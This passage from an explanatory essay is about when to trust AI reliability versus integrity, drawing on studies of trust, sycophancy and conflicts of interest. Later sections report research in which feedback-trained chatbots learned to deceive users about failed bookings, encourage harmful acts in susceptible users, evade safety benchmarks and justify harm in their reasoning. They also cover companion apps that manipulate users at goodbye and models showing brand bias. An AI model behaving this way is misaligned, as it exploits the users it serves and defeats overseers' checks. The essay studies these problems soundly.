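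These participants may have meant only that an intelligent AI would know more about morality, which would be sensible, since understanding a moral norm takes some intelligence. But a person can understand a norm and not care about it, as some psychopaths do. Myers and Everett therefore distinguished moral competence from moral motivation in their later studies. Moral competence was the ability to understand norms, predict the good and bad effects of an action, and explain why it was right or wrong. Moral motivation was concern to avoid harm, help others and be fair. They also told participants to think of intelligence purely as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those were.

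People inferred both moral competence and moral motivation from intelligence, but the effect was larger for competence. Among 353 people who read about either high or low intelligence, the effect size was 0.50 for moral competence and 0.16 for moral motivation. Another 362 people gave ratings before and after a rise in intelligence, and their ratings changed.

| Change in average rating (7-point scale) | OmegaAI | Tom |
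|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | +2.5 | +2.4 |
| Moral motivation | +1.8 | +0.8 |
| Trustworthiness | +2.0 | +0.2 |
| Danger | −0.4 | +0.5 |

People expected greater intelligence to improve Tom's and OmegaAI's grasp of morality about equally. But they expected it to improve OmegaAI's motives about twice as much as Tom's, and it made only OmegaAI seem significantly more trustworthy. Myers and Everett had expected a weaker link between intelligence and morality for machines, because people depend on cooperation and so have practical reasons to behave morally, which a machine may lack. They suggest that people think of human morality as partly intuitive but assume that a machine would have to work out what is moral.

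Participants knew almost nothing else about OmegaAI, so they may simply have used the only information they had. The last study partly answers this objection. In it, 365 people rated how the breakthrough would change each quality, on a scale from −50 to 50 with "remain the same" in the middle. They could easily have chosen the midpoint for the AI's motives, but on average they expected those motives to improve. The expected improvement in moral motivation was 0.92 standard deviations for OmegaAI and 0.89 for Tom, so the gap between machine and human disappeared when the question was asked this way. People who expected a larger improvement in motives also expected a larger rise in trustworthiness. Once motives were taken into account, people who expected a larger improvement in moral competence expected a slightly smaller rise in trustworthiness.

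Psychologists call the tendency for one good impression to colour all others a halo effect. Myers and Everett doubt that it fully explains their results, because intelligence affected some ratings much more than others. This was clearest for danger, as greater intelligence made AI seem more dangerous in some of the nine studies, less dangerous in others and made no difference in the rest. In the last study, people expected OmegaAI to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous. Jian, Bisantz and Drury's scale would partly hide such a result because it gives a single score, which rises when people agree with "I can trust the system" and falls when they agree that the system's action will have a harmful outcome.

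The effects are large and consistent, but the participants, who lived in the United Kingdom, were judging a description of an imaginary AI. They did not use a system or stand to lose anything by trusting it. Everett (2026), in *Experimental Studies on Perceptions of AI Intelligence and Morality, 2022-2025*, dates the data collection to 2023, when people had much less experience of capable AI assistants. Myers and Everett varied intelligence and morality one at a time. They recommend an experiment that varies both together, which would show how people judge an AI they know to be intelligent and immoral.

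### When the inference is sound

Whether it is a mistake to infer morality from intelligence depends partly on a philosophical dispute. According to the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong defended in the early 2010s, an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. Armstrong asks how good at chess a computer would have to become before it started to feed the hungry. Some philosophers disagree because they think a sufficiently rational agent would discover moral truths and be motivated by them.

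The thesis allows for a correlation in practice, and Myers and Everett accept that, among AI systems now in use, more capable models tend to agree more closely with human moral judgements. They attribute this largely to developers, who train models on human feedback and test them for harmful behaviour. Capable models that lack this training, or have had their safety training removed, do not show the same agreement. People who trust a model's morals because it is intelligent may therefore be roughly correct, but for a mistaken reason.

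Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 100 assistants on the market and 50 of them are highly capable. Because of careful training, 40 of the 50 capable assistants serve their users faithfully, compared with 20 of the other 50. A user who learns that an assistant is capable should then raise the probability that it is faithful from 60% to 80%. Now suppose that the companies with the best models start to sell recommendations, and only 15 of their 50 assistants remain faithful. Learning that an assistant is capable should now lower the probability from 35% to 30%. Users who still treat capability as a sign of faithfulness will trust the wrong assistants, and they will not be able to detect the change from how capable the assistants are.

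The correlation that Myers and Everett describe may also be of little use to a buyer. It concerns how well models match people's moral judgements, and a model that matches them well can still rank headphones by commission if its operator programs it to. Myers and Everett also raise the political worry that people may see less need for the safety work that produces the correlation if they believe that AI becomes safer simply by becoming more intelligent.

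People might also misread an AI's bad values as a lack of skill. In the first main study, participants trusted an AI of low morality more than a man of low morality. Myers and Everett suggest that people readily imagine an immoral man as cruel, but think of an immoral AI as unable to understand right and wrong. If so, a buyer who catches an assistant favouring a paying seller may conclude that the assistant needs a better model, when the operator's formula is causing the bias.

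### Friendly conversation and false claims

A chatbot's manner can affect how accurate people think it is, even though manner is no evidence of accuracy. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested this with 477 people who believed they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose a question from a list and received an answer that contained false information, in either a highly conversational style or a less conversational one. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that one of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

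Participants found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar explain this by what they call the negative machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgements or detect emotions. A conversational style made people less likely to apply it.

The experiment also tested ways to make people more careful. Some participants saw a small icon that warned of possible errors, some had to click a button to check the answer before they could continue, some could choose whether to click it, and some had no button. The icon alone did not help. Trust fell only among people who clicked to check, and nearly half of those with a choice clicked. People who chose to click may have been more sceptical to begin with, so the button may not explain all of their drop in trust.

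Liao and Sundar measured belief in the assistant's information, which is a matter of reliability. The rule of thumb concerns what machines can do, and a conversational assistant may simply have seemed better able to understand the question. The result does not establish that people thought the assistant was well-meaning and therefore accurate.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested the effect of apparent goodwill more directly by varying how warm a chatbot was. People who used it to search for information agreed with more of its wrong answers when it was warm. Whether they used the available fact-checking tools depended on the person, as some always checked and others never did. Warmth is a cue to benevolence, but here it affected judgements of accuracy. Both impressions can also rise together. According to a preprint that Everett and colleagues cite, people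 see flattering chatbots as more intelligent and more moral.

### Explanations that express integrity

Developers can also make a system express integrity in words. In *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024) tested whether this helps people trust a system to the right degree. Their 160 participants estimated the calories in photographed dishes from around the world, with help from an AI assistant that was right in 11 of 15 rounds.

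In each round, participants picked one of four calorie counts, then saw the assistant's answer and its explanation. They indicated whether they thought the assistant could estimate the calories better than they could, and chose whether to submit its answer or their own. They gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 10 for a wrong one, and the top three scorers qualified for a €15 voucher.

The explanations came in four versions, each of which 40 people saw:

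- The basic version listed the ingredients the assistant had recognised, the source of its data and its estimate.
- The honesty version added "I think it is important to be honest", followed by how confident the assistant was and why.
- The transparency version stressed openness instead and described how the assistant had reached its answer, for example by comparing the dish with a similar one.
- The fairness version disclosed possible bias in the data. For one curry, it stated that everyone who had labelled the ingredients came from a Western population and that none was listed as a chef.

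Mehrotra and colleagues counted trust as appropriate if participants judged correctly whether they or the assistant would do better, and chose accordingly. This happened in 55% of rounds with the fairness version, compared with 43% for honesty, 41% for transparency and 42% for the basic version. The honesty and transparency explanations were about as long as the fairness ones, so length does not explain the difference.

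The improvement is smaller than it looks, however. Participants sometimes chose against their own judgement and happened to be right, for instance when they submitted the assistant's answer although they thought they could do better. Such rounds did not count as appropriate trust, and their share fell from 33% with the basic version to 22% with the fairness version. The share of rounds in which participants chose the worse of the two estimates hardly changed, from about 25% to 24%. The fairness explanations mainly made people's choices match their beliefs more often, and did little to improve the choices.

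Participants also recorded their trust on a meter from 0 to 100 after each round. According to an early report on the experiment, *Building Appropriate Trust in AI* (Mehrotra et al.), trust fell by an average of about 15 points when a wrong answer followed a right one, and about 35 points after two wrong answers in a row. Trust grew and recovered best with the honesty explanations, but they did not match trust to performance noticeably better than the basic version did.

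Although the explanations were about integrity, the experiment bears mainly on reliability. Mehrotra and colleagues defined the assistant's trustworthiness as how close its estimate came to the correct count, and nobody gained from a wrong estimate. The explanations also contained information about reliability. A participant who read that no chef had labelled the curry had a reason to doubt that estimate, whatever they thought of the assistant's principles.

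To test trust in integrity, the experiment would have needed a version of the assistant with a conflict of interest, such as one whose operator took money from a restaurant chain to understate the calories in its dishes. That version could have displayed the same sentence about the importance of honesty, so participants would have needed another way to tell the two versions apart.

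## How the task and the risk decide which trust matters

An assistant that takes money from a restaurant chain to understate calories could spoil a diet. A similar arrangement in a system that advises people with chest pain could kill them. How good a user's grounds for trust have to be, and whether they should concern reliability or integrity, depends on the use. Four questions help to work this out:

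- What does an error cost?
- Can the user check the result in time?
- Does anyone gain if the system acts against the user?
- Can the system find and use the user's weak points?

The more serious the consequences of an error, the more reliable the system has to be. Integrity matters more if somebody gains when the system acts against its user, and more still if the system can find the user's weak points. Both matter less if the user can check the results. These factors show how much the user would risk by assuming that the system is reliable or honest, but not whether it is.

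### Errors and checks

The invoice firm's threshold for relying on its system depended on a clerk having time to check. A driver has no time to check whether the emergency brake has detected a child in the road, so the useful comparison is between having the brake and not having it.

An automatic brake can be reliable enough as a backup but not as a replacement for the driver's attention. Suppose that drivers without the brake fail to react in time to 100 out of 1,000 sudden hazards, and that the brake catches 90 of those 100. Crashes fall from 100 to 10. If the drivers then leave all the braking to the brake, it has to deal with all 1,000 hazards. It still misses one in ten, so crashes rise back to 100.

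A check that comes too late for one decision may still help with the next. A listener can skip a dull song and, after a week, know whether the playlist is any good. Learning by trial and error works when losses are small and recur, but it isn't a safe way to learn which chest pains are heart attacks.

Checks are less effective against a lack of integrity than against unreliability. A clerk who compares the system's copy with the original invoice will see a wrong digit, no matter who benefits from it. A buyer who checks the price and battery life of the recommended headphones won't learn about a better pair whose maker paid no commission, and asking the same assistant for a second opinion won't help.

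### Gains and weak points

The party that gains may be the system's operator, an advertiser, an employer or an insurer. It can gain without having planned anything, as in the case of the assistant that learned to flatter from buyers' ratings.

When someone else gains from how a system behaves, that matters to the user only as much as the user can lose from it. A music service that pays less for some songs than for others has a reason to play the cheaper ones more often. The listener may never find out, but loses little more than some enjoyment.

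A system that can identify its users' weak points can cost them more money. Suppose 50 of a health app's 1,000 users are so anxious that they would buy a useless $200 supplement. If the app cannot identify them, it has to push the supplement on everyone, and many of the other 950 will complain. If it can identify the 50 from their conversations, its operator earns the same $10,000 without bothering anyone else. An inspector using an ordinary test account will then probably see nothing wrong.

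Companion chatbots gather this kind of knowledge during normal use. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026), in *The User-In-Context Framework*, point out that such a chatbot adapts to its user over time, so the user's 500th exchange is with a meaningfully different chatbot from the tenth. They also list outside influences that the user cannot see, including the operator's engagement figures and retention goals, and unannounced changes to the model.

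Knowledge of a user's weak points can also help the user. A chatbot that detects loneliness could suggest phoning a friend, although the operator may earn less if the user does. Such knowledge is therefore most dangerous when someone also gains from exploiting it.

| Use | Cost of an error | Can the user check in time? | Who gains from acting against the user? | Access to weak points | Main need |
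|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency brake | Injury or death | No | Nobody | None | Reliability |
| Music playlist | A dull song | Yes, by listening | Perhaps the service, if some songs cost it less | Little | Little of either |
| Companion chatbot | Usually small, but very large in a crisis | Single replies, but hardly the long-term effect | The operator, if longer use earns it more | Extensive | Integrity, and reliability in a crisis |
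| Medical triage chatbot that an insurer pays for | Illness or death | Rarely | The insurer, if fewer patients seek care | Symptoms, fears and perhaps money worries | Both |

The needs can change within a single conversation. A companion chatbot does no harm if it forgets the name of the user's cat. But if the user mentions suicide, a misunderstanding could be fatal, so reliability matters as much as it does for the brake.

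### Where a simple rule fails

A simple summary of the table, that high risk needs reliability and personal vulnerability needs integrity, fits the emergency brake and the companion chatbot but fits other cases badly. A blind person who uses a machine to read letters aloud is vulnerable because they cannot check what it reads. But they need accuracy from the machine rather than integrity, since nobody gains when it misreads a letter.

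The rule fails more seriously for the triage chatbot, which asks about a user's symptoms and advises them to go to hospital or stay at home. The risk is high, so by the simple rule the chatbot mainly has to be reliable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital visit costs the patient $200 in fees and lost time, and that staying at home with a real emergency does $50,000 worth of harm. If r is the chance of an emergency, the patient should go when

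50,000 × r > 200,

which means whenever r is above 0.4%. The insurer pays a further $1,000 for each visit. If the chatbot's formula includes that cost, it recommends a visit only when

50,000 × r > 1,200,

or when r is above 2.4%. Patients whose risk lies between 0.4% and 2.4% will stay at home, although they would be better off going.

If 10,000 patients in this range, with an average risk of 1%, all go to hospital, the visits cost them $2 million in total, and doctors catch all 100 emergencies. If they all stay at home, the 100 emergencies cause $5 million worth of harm, while the insurer saves $10 million on visits. Staying at home therefore leaves the patients $3 million worse off. Better medical knowledge would not help them, because the chatbot already estimated every patient's risk correctly.

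The insurer's version would even look better on a simple count of errors. Of the 10,000 patients it keeps at home, 9,900 had no emergency, so it is right 99% of the time. A version that serves the patients sends those 9,900 to hospital unnecessarily and is right 1% of the time. Patients' own experience is just as misleading, because 99 out of 100 recover at home and may conclude that the advice was good.

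The insurer could reply that a $1,000 visit is poor value when the risk is only 1%, and that paying for such visits would raise everyone's premiums. This may be fair, and a triage system can weigh costs without losing its integrity if it does so in a way that patients know about and can accept. A patient who thinks the chatbot considers only their health will follow its advice when they might otherwise have called a doctor. The conflict is smaller when the insurance contract makes the insurer pay for treating missed emergencies, because the insurer then gains less from them.

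### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Only trust in their reliability would matter under the simple rule, because the risk is extreme and nobody is exploiting a personal weakness of the soldiers who use them.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, explains why reliability is not enough. A system might reliably find and hit enemy vehicles without ever taking nearby civilians into account. The principle of proportionality in the laws of war forbids attacks that cause excessive civilian harm compared with their military advantage, so soldiers must sometimes hold fire even when they could destroy the target. Wood concludes that a system that strikes less reliably may be more ethical if it holds back because of safeguards for civilians.

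Suppose two drones each find 100 enemy vehicles, 30 of them so close to civilians that an attack would be unlawful. An unrestrained drone destroys all 100. A restrained drone destroys 65 of the 70 lawful targets and spares the 30 near civilians. The unrestrained drone destroys more vehicles, 100 to 65, but the restrained drone makes more correct decisions, 95 to 70.

One could describe integrity as reliability at a more broadly defined task, and say that the restrained drone is more reliable at fighting lawfully. That is reasonable, but someone has to decide that restraint is part of the task. An army may prefer to judge the drone by how many vehicles it destroys, and the civilians who would suffer from that choice have no say in it.

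The four questions concern only the user, so they leave out the civilians. A drone that kills bystanders to destroy a target is not acting against its user. The questions therefore need to cover everyone the system affects.

Wood also argues that whether a drone is trustworthy may depend on the mission. Peacekeepers might find a purely offensive drone deeply untrustworthy, while a regular unit at war with a comparable army might trust the same drone highly because it kills enemies reliably. The argument is convincing about performance, since peacekeepers have little use for that ability, but less convincing about restraint, because both forces have a duty to spare civilians.

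Requiring a person to approve each strike would add a check only if that person could examine the recommendation. Wood notes that soldiers usually have very little time and may be unable to seek outside information. Everett and colleagues cite a simulated drone strike task in which people felt less responsible for their decisions when an AI assisted them. A hurried operator who feels less responsible may approve whatever the system proposes.

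### A better rule

A better rule is based on the losses that nobody would catch in time. The need for reliability depends on how much people could lose through accidental errors, and the need for integrity on how much they could lose because the system serves a competing aim. That aim may be to earn a commission, save on hospital visits or destroy a vehicle, and the loss may fall on the user or on somebody else.

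High stakes and personal vulnerability can increase the need for reliability or integrity, because people have more to lose. The blind person's reading machine needs to be reliable because accidents are the main danger. The triage chatbot and the autonomous weapon also need integrity, because each may serve an aim that competes with somebody's safety.

Improving a system's reliability can also make its integrity the larger concern, even if nobody behaves any worse than before. Suppose that the triage chatbot misjudges one patient in 1,000 by accident, at a cost of $50,000 each time, or $50 per patient on average. The insurer's costs change the advice for one patient in ten, and each of them loses $300 on average, which adds $30 per patient. The conflict of interest then accounts for about 38% of the total loss. If a better model makes only a tenth as many accidental errors, those errors cost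 $5 per patient, and the conflict accounts for about 86% of the remaining loss.

### Performance and morality across 20 systems

People's trust partly follows this argument. Everett and colleagues report that in Claessens and Everett's 2026 study of 20 AI systems, perceived performance was the stronger indicator of trust for some systems, such as the AI in Google Maps, and perceived morality was for others, such as autonomous killer drones. This difference is roughly what one would expect from the four questions, since a wrong strike kills people and a wrong turn usually delays them by a few minutes. Everett and colleagues also cite research finding that people strongly disapprove of autonomous weapons in military strikes, largely because they see these weapons as less moral.

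However, a quality can be essential to trust without predicting it. Suppose everyone who rates a navigation app gives its honesty 6 out of 7, while their ratings of its accuracy range from 3 to 7. Of the two, only accuracy can then help explain why some of them trust the app more than others do. Yet they might all delete the app if they learned that it sent them past shops that paid for the traffic. Similarly, performance may predict little about trust in killer drones if most people agree that the drones hit their targets.

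Correlations also don't show the direction of influence. People may call killer drones moral because they already approve of them, and a general enthusiasm for technology could raise ratings of performance, morality and trust together. The 20 systems also differ in familiarity, since many people have used a navigation app and hardly anyone has used a killer drone. An experiment could avoid these problems by giving all participants the same triage advice from a chatbot and telling half that a hospital pays for the chatbot and the other half that an insurer does.

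A 2023 meta-analysis by Kaplan and colleagues shows a similar pattern across broader types of system. As Everett and colleagues summarise it, performance predicted trust in all five types of AI, but more strongly for general algorithms and automated vehicles than for social robots and chatbots. This may be because people can see whether a car stays in its lane more easily than whether a chatbot's advice is good. Pooling many studies makes an estimate more precise, but pooled correlations still don't show that performance causes trust.

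Other large studies suggest that people look for more than performance. *Warmth, Competence, and the Determinants of Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compared 19 possible influences on trust in a survey of 2,187 people in China. The AI's warmth and competence mattered most, though warmth is only a cue to benevolence. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analytic review of when people prefer AI to humans, explains the conflicting findings in terms of capability and personalisation. A system can have both even if its operator has a conflict of interest.

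### Objective tasks and familiar fields

Trust in AI also depends on the type of task. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that people tend to trust AI more with technical tasks that involve data analysis than with tasks that require social and emotional intelligence. *Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains* describes earlier findings that people are more confident in AI for computational or low-stakes tasks, such as sorting data, and more sceptical of it in healthcare, criminal justice and autonomous transport.

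Sorting data is both objective and low in risk, so findings about it do not show whether its objectivity or its low risk makes people confident. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* treats the two as separate influences on how much people want AI involved in a task. The distinction matters because a task can be objective but dangerous, like calculating a drug dose, or subjective but harmless, like choosing a song.

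Objective tasks are often easier to check, and passing those checks is a good reason to trust a system's reliability. But the objectivity of the task is a poor guide to the system's integrity. Estimating whether a patient needs a doctor looks like a calculation, for example, but the formula may include the insurer's costs.

In a global survey of 48,340 people that Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues published in 2025, almost half were willing to trust AI overall. Everett and colleagues report that respondents trusted AI in healthcare more than generative AI or AI for managing staff. People may be considering who gains, since doctors usually want their patients to recover, while an employer uses staff-management software for its own benefit. If people went mainly by how much harm an error could do, their greater trust in healthcare AI would be surprising, because medical errors can kill.

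But the survey does not show that respondents reasoned this way. They may have extended their trust in doctors to anything medical, in which case they would trust the insurer's triage chatbot more than its funding justifies. Trust was also higher in emerging economies such as Nigeria, India and Egypt. Everett and colleagues suggest that this may reflect people's trust in their governments to regulate AI. That would be relevant to integrity, because regulation can make it less profitable to act against users.

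### Risk and dishonesty as separate objections

*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail about what people weigh when they judge whether a use of AI is acceptable. The study surveyed 589 Americans about 100 ways of using or treating AI. Each participant considered 12 of them, marked whether each one was risky, created a benefit, was dishonest, was unnatural or reduced accountability, and then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7.

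Letting an AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons came last, with an average of 1.31. Of the participants who considered it, 94% called it risky and only 8% saw a benefit. Across all 100 uses, risk and benefit together accounted for 69.6% of the variation in acceptability. Adding dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability raised the figure to 91.4%.

Risk and dishonesty were almost unrelated across the 100 uses (a correlation of 0.04), so people evidently do not treat dishonesty as just another danger. For uses by organisations, dishonesty had a larger effect than risk. With the other qualities held constant, the model predicts that a use everyone calls dishonest will score about 2.3 points lower than one that nobody calls dishonest, compared with a difference of about 1.6 points for risk.

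The 91.4% figure probably exaggerates how well these qualities explain people's judgements. The same participants gave both sets of answers, and someone who dislikes a use may tick every fault on the list. Eriksson and colleagues tried to remove this effect by averaging the perceptions of people who accepted a use with those of people who rejected it. The five qualities then accounted for 46.6% of the variation.

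Acceptability also differs from trust, since a person may think it acceptable for others to use a companion chatbot without trusting one. And sometimes the dishonest party was a person, such as a user who lies to an AI assistant about their preferences, so the results do not directly measure trust in a system's integrity.

### Severe errors and high stakes

Experiments can give better evidence of cause because researchers randomly assign what each participant sees. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) tested how people react to errors in a high-stakes and a lower-stakes setting. Their 364 participants used a simulated image classifier, either as military operators looking for security risks or as social media moderators protecting children from harmful pictures.

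Each participant saw the classifier's verdicts on 14 images. It made no mistakes for some participants, but for the others it wrongly flagged one harmless image as dangerous, at the beginning, the end or a random point. The mistake was either severe or minor, as rated beforehand by 117 other people. Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5.

Trust averaged 3.03 in the conditions with severe mistakes and 3.27 in those with minor ones. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came last. One participant wrote that the device "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one", which fits the argument about the consequences of mistakes.

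The evidence about stakes is weaker. The setting had no significant effect on trust overall, but when Freel and colleagues compared individual conditions, they found significant differences only in the military setting. Trust there was 0.85 points lower after a severe mistake at the end than after no mistake, while the 0.55-point drop in the social media setting was not significant. They conclude that people are more sensitive to such errors in the military setting.

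However, the fact that one drop was significant and the other was not does not show that the drops differ in size. With 16 conditions, each average comes from only about 23 people, so a gap of 0.3 points between the drops could easily be due to chance. Participants also only imagined the stakes, so trusting the classifier wrongly put nobody in danger.

The effect of timing is harder to justify than the effect of severity. A mistake does the same harm whether it comes first or last, and either way the classifier was right about 13 images out of 14. A late mistake could mean that the system has got worse, but one mistake is weak evidence of that. Freel and colleagues warn that designers could exploit the effect of timing by arranging a system's outputs so that a session ends well.

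### Trust that runs against the need

Everett and colleagues report that people are more likely to trust AI when a task leaves them less mental capacity to spare. Relying on a system more when busy can be sensible, because checking it takes attention needed for the task. But a busy user is also less likely to catch the system's errors, and the user's workload does not make the system more trustworthy.

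A system's communication style and design can also influence trust where the stakes call for better evidence. Dolan (2026), in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, describes a study in which trust in an AI's moral recommendations depended on how well its communication style matched the severity of the situation. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) cites evidence that trust may fall less when a system becomes less reliable if its design is humanlike.

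The people who trust companion chatbots most may be those who most need evidence of the chatbots' integrity. Fabes and colleagues cite research in which lonelier people tended to trust chatbots more. They also describe a four-week experiment in which people who trusted a chatbot more at the start tended to become more dependent on it. Neither finding shows that loneliness or trust was the cause, because the researchers did not assign people to be lonely or trusting. Whatever the reason for their trust, lonely users have more to lose if the operator profits from their dependence.

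People's trust also depends on whether a system favours them. Everett and colleagues cite evidence that people trust self-driving cars more when the cars protect passengers rather than pedestrians, and that people are less likely to see an AI's unfair decision as unjust when they benefit from it. A passenger's trust in a self-driving car is therefore not evidence that the car is safe for pedestrians.

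## Reliable systems that work against their users

A shopping assistant that weighs commissions when it recommends products works against its users because its operator programmed it to. But a system can also learn to exploit people without being instructed to, if its developer trains it to increase a measure such as approval, time spent or sales. The system may increase that measure very reliably, and its average scores may not reveal the problem.

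### From a measure to exploitation

Training a system on user approval favours whatever behaviour earns it. For most users this may well mean good service, since people tend to approve of sound advice. But some users also reward behaviour that harms them. Someone who wants to start drinking again, for example, may give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that encourages it. If such users can be identified from what they write, training will favour a system that identifies them and treats them differently from everyone else.

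In this invented example, a chatbot has 10,000 users, 200 of whom are susceptible in this way. The figures show how many users approve when the chatbot is frank and when it flatters them.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Approval among 9,800 ordinary users | Approval among 200 susceptible users | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank with everyone | 80% | 40% | 79.2% |
| Flatters everyone | 60% | 90% | 60.6% |
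| Flatters only the susceptible | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

Until a chatbot can tell the two groups apart, it scores highest by being frank with everyone. After that, it gains a percentage point by flattering the 200. Exploiting users therefore raises its score only once it can read them well, and the developer sees only the slight increase.

A safety tester who reads the replies to 100 random users will find about two harmful ones on average, and has a 13% chance of finding none. As with the health app, an ordinary test account may reveal nothing.

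### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced this result in an experiment, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot towards the best-rated replies and away from the worst-rated ones.

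At first, all the simulated users rewarded harmful behaviour. In one setting, they told the chatbot they wanted to do something destructive, such as taking drugs, and approved if it supported them. In another, they wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging the drug use and telling users that failed bookings had gone through. It also learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

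The researchers then made only some of the users in the therapy setting susceptible. The background text for these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the text for the others implied that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave the rest appropriate advice. It did so even when the text did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

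Standard benchmarks did not detect the change. Williams and colleagues tested for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The chatbot trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored the same as the original model.

Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding safety examples until they made up as much as 75% of the training data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. The researchers also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead steered customers away from them, which is harder to detect. When the researchers had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so a developer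 checking that reasoning would have found little sign of bad intent.

The experiment shows that training a system to win users' approval can lead it to exploit them, but not how often this happens in real systems. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm, and real people may give weaker signs of what they will reward. The models were also small by current standards, although a larger one with 27 billion parameters behaved the same way. Williams and colleagues reply that their result requires only a small minority of real users to behave like the simulated ones. That is a modest assumption for a product with millions of users.

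### Companion apps that discourage goodbyes

The natural measure for a companion app is how long people use it, because many of these apps earn money from advertisements, subscriptions or in-app purchases. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what such apps do when a user says goodbye. In 200 trials with each of six popular apps, a language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving.

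Five of the apps responded with emotional manipulation in 374 of 1,000 cases (37.4%). The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Most often, the companion suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the companion, or described the companion physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellbeing app owned by a public benefit corporation, never used these tactics.

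This contrast is consistent with commercial incentives shaping the replies, but it rests on a single exception. It also doesn't show that anyone intended the characters to be clingy. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters chosen at random, and some of these may be clingy because their writers wanted drama. If the app promotes the characters that keep users longest, the effect on users is much the same as if the clinginess were intended.

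To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Those who received a neutral goodbye stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. All five manipulative replies kept people longer. The most effective was "before you go, I want to say one more thing", after which people stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages.

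People stayed because the hook made them curious or the more forceful replies made them angry enough to answer back, not because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. An operator that looked only at time spent would count all of these conversations as engagement.

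In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it does not depend on a long relationship. A minute and a half is a small loss, but the experiments do not show how such replies affect someone who gets them every night for a year.

### A benchmark for manipulative behaviour

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose models for "dark patterns", which are designs that manipulate people into acting against their own intentions, often for profit. It used 660 prompts meant to provoke six kinds of behaviour in 14 models from five companies. Three of those models also judged the replies.

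The judges found a dark pattern in 48% of conversations, with rates for individual models between 30% and 61%. The rate was 77% for user retention, where a chatbot tries to foster a friendship in ways that may misrepresent what it is, and 13% for sycophancy.

The researchers wrote the prompts to bring out manipulative behaviour, so the overall figure does not mean that half of ordinary conversations are manipulative. Some categories also do not involve acting against the user. A model that writes misinformation on request, for example, follows its user's instructions but harms other people. In the most common category, at 79%, a model changed the meaning of a text it was supposed to summarise or rephrase, which may often be simple incompetence.

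The category closest to a conflict of interest is brand bias, in which a model makes its own developer's products look better than they are. The average rate was 29%, but it was 64% for GPT-4 and 1% for Mistral 7B. Kran and colleagues conclude that companies explicitly designed some models to favour their own products, but the test does not establish this. GPT-4 may have praised OpenAI's products because they were discussed most in its training data. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about the assistants of late 2026.

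### Flattery raises both kinds of trust

Flattery can appeal to most users, not only a vulnerable minority, because most people like to hear that they are right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave eleven language models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. An earlier version, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), lists GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 among the models and dates the tests to between March and August 2025.

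This rate is far above DarkBench's 13% for sycophancy, but DarkBench counted dishonesty that reinforces a user's opinions, while Cheng and colleagues counted approval of what the user had done.

They then tested how flattery affects people. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified. Participants with the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other participants did, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends.

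Participants also trusted the flattering chatbot more. On Malle and Ullman's measure, performance trust was 8% higher and moral trust, which includes integrity, was 9% higher. Participants were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. The chatbot was instructed to approve of whatever they had done, yet some participants praised such chatbots as fair or objective.

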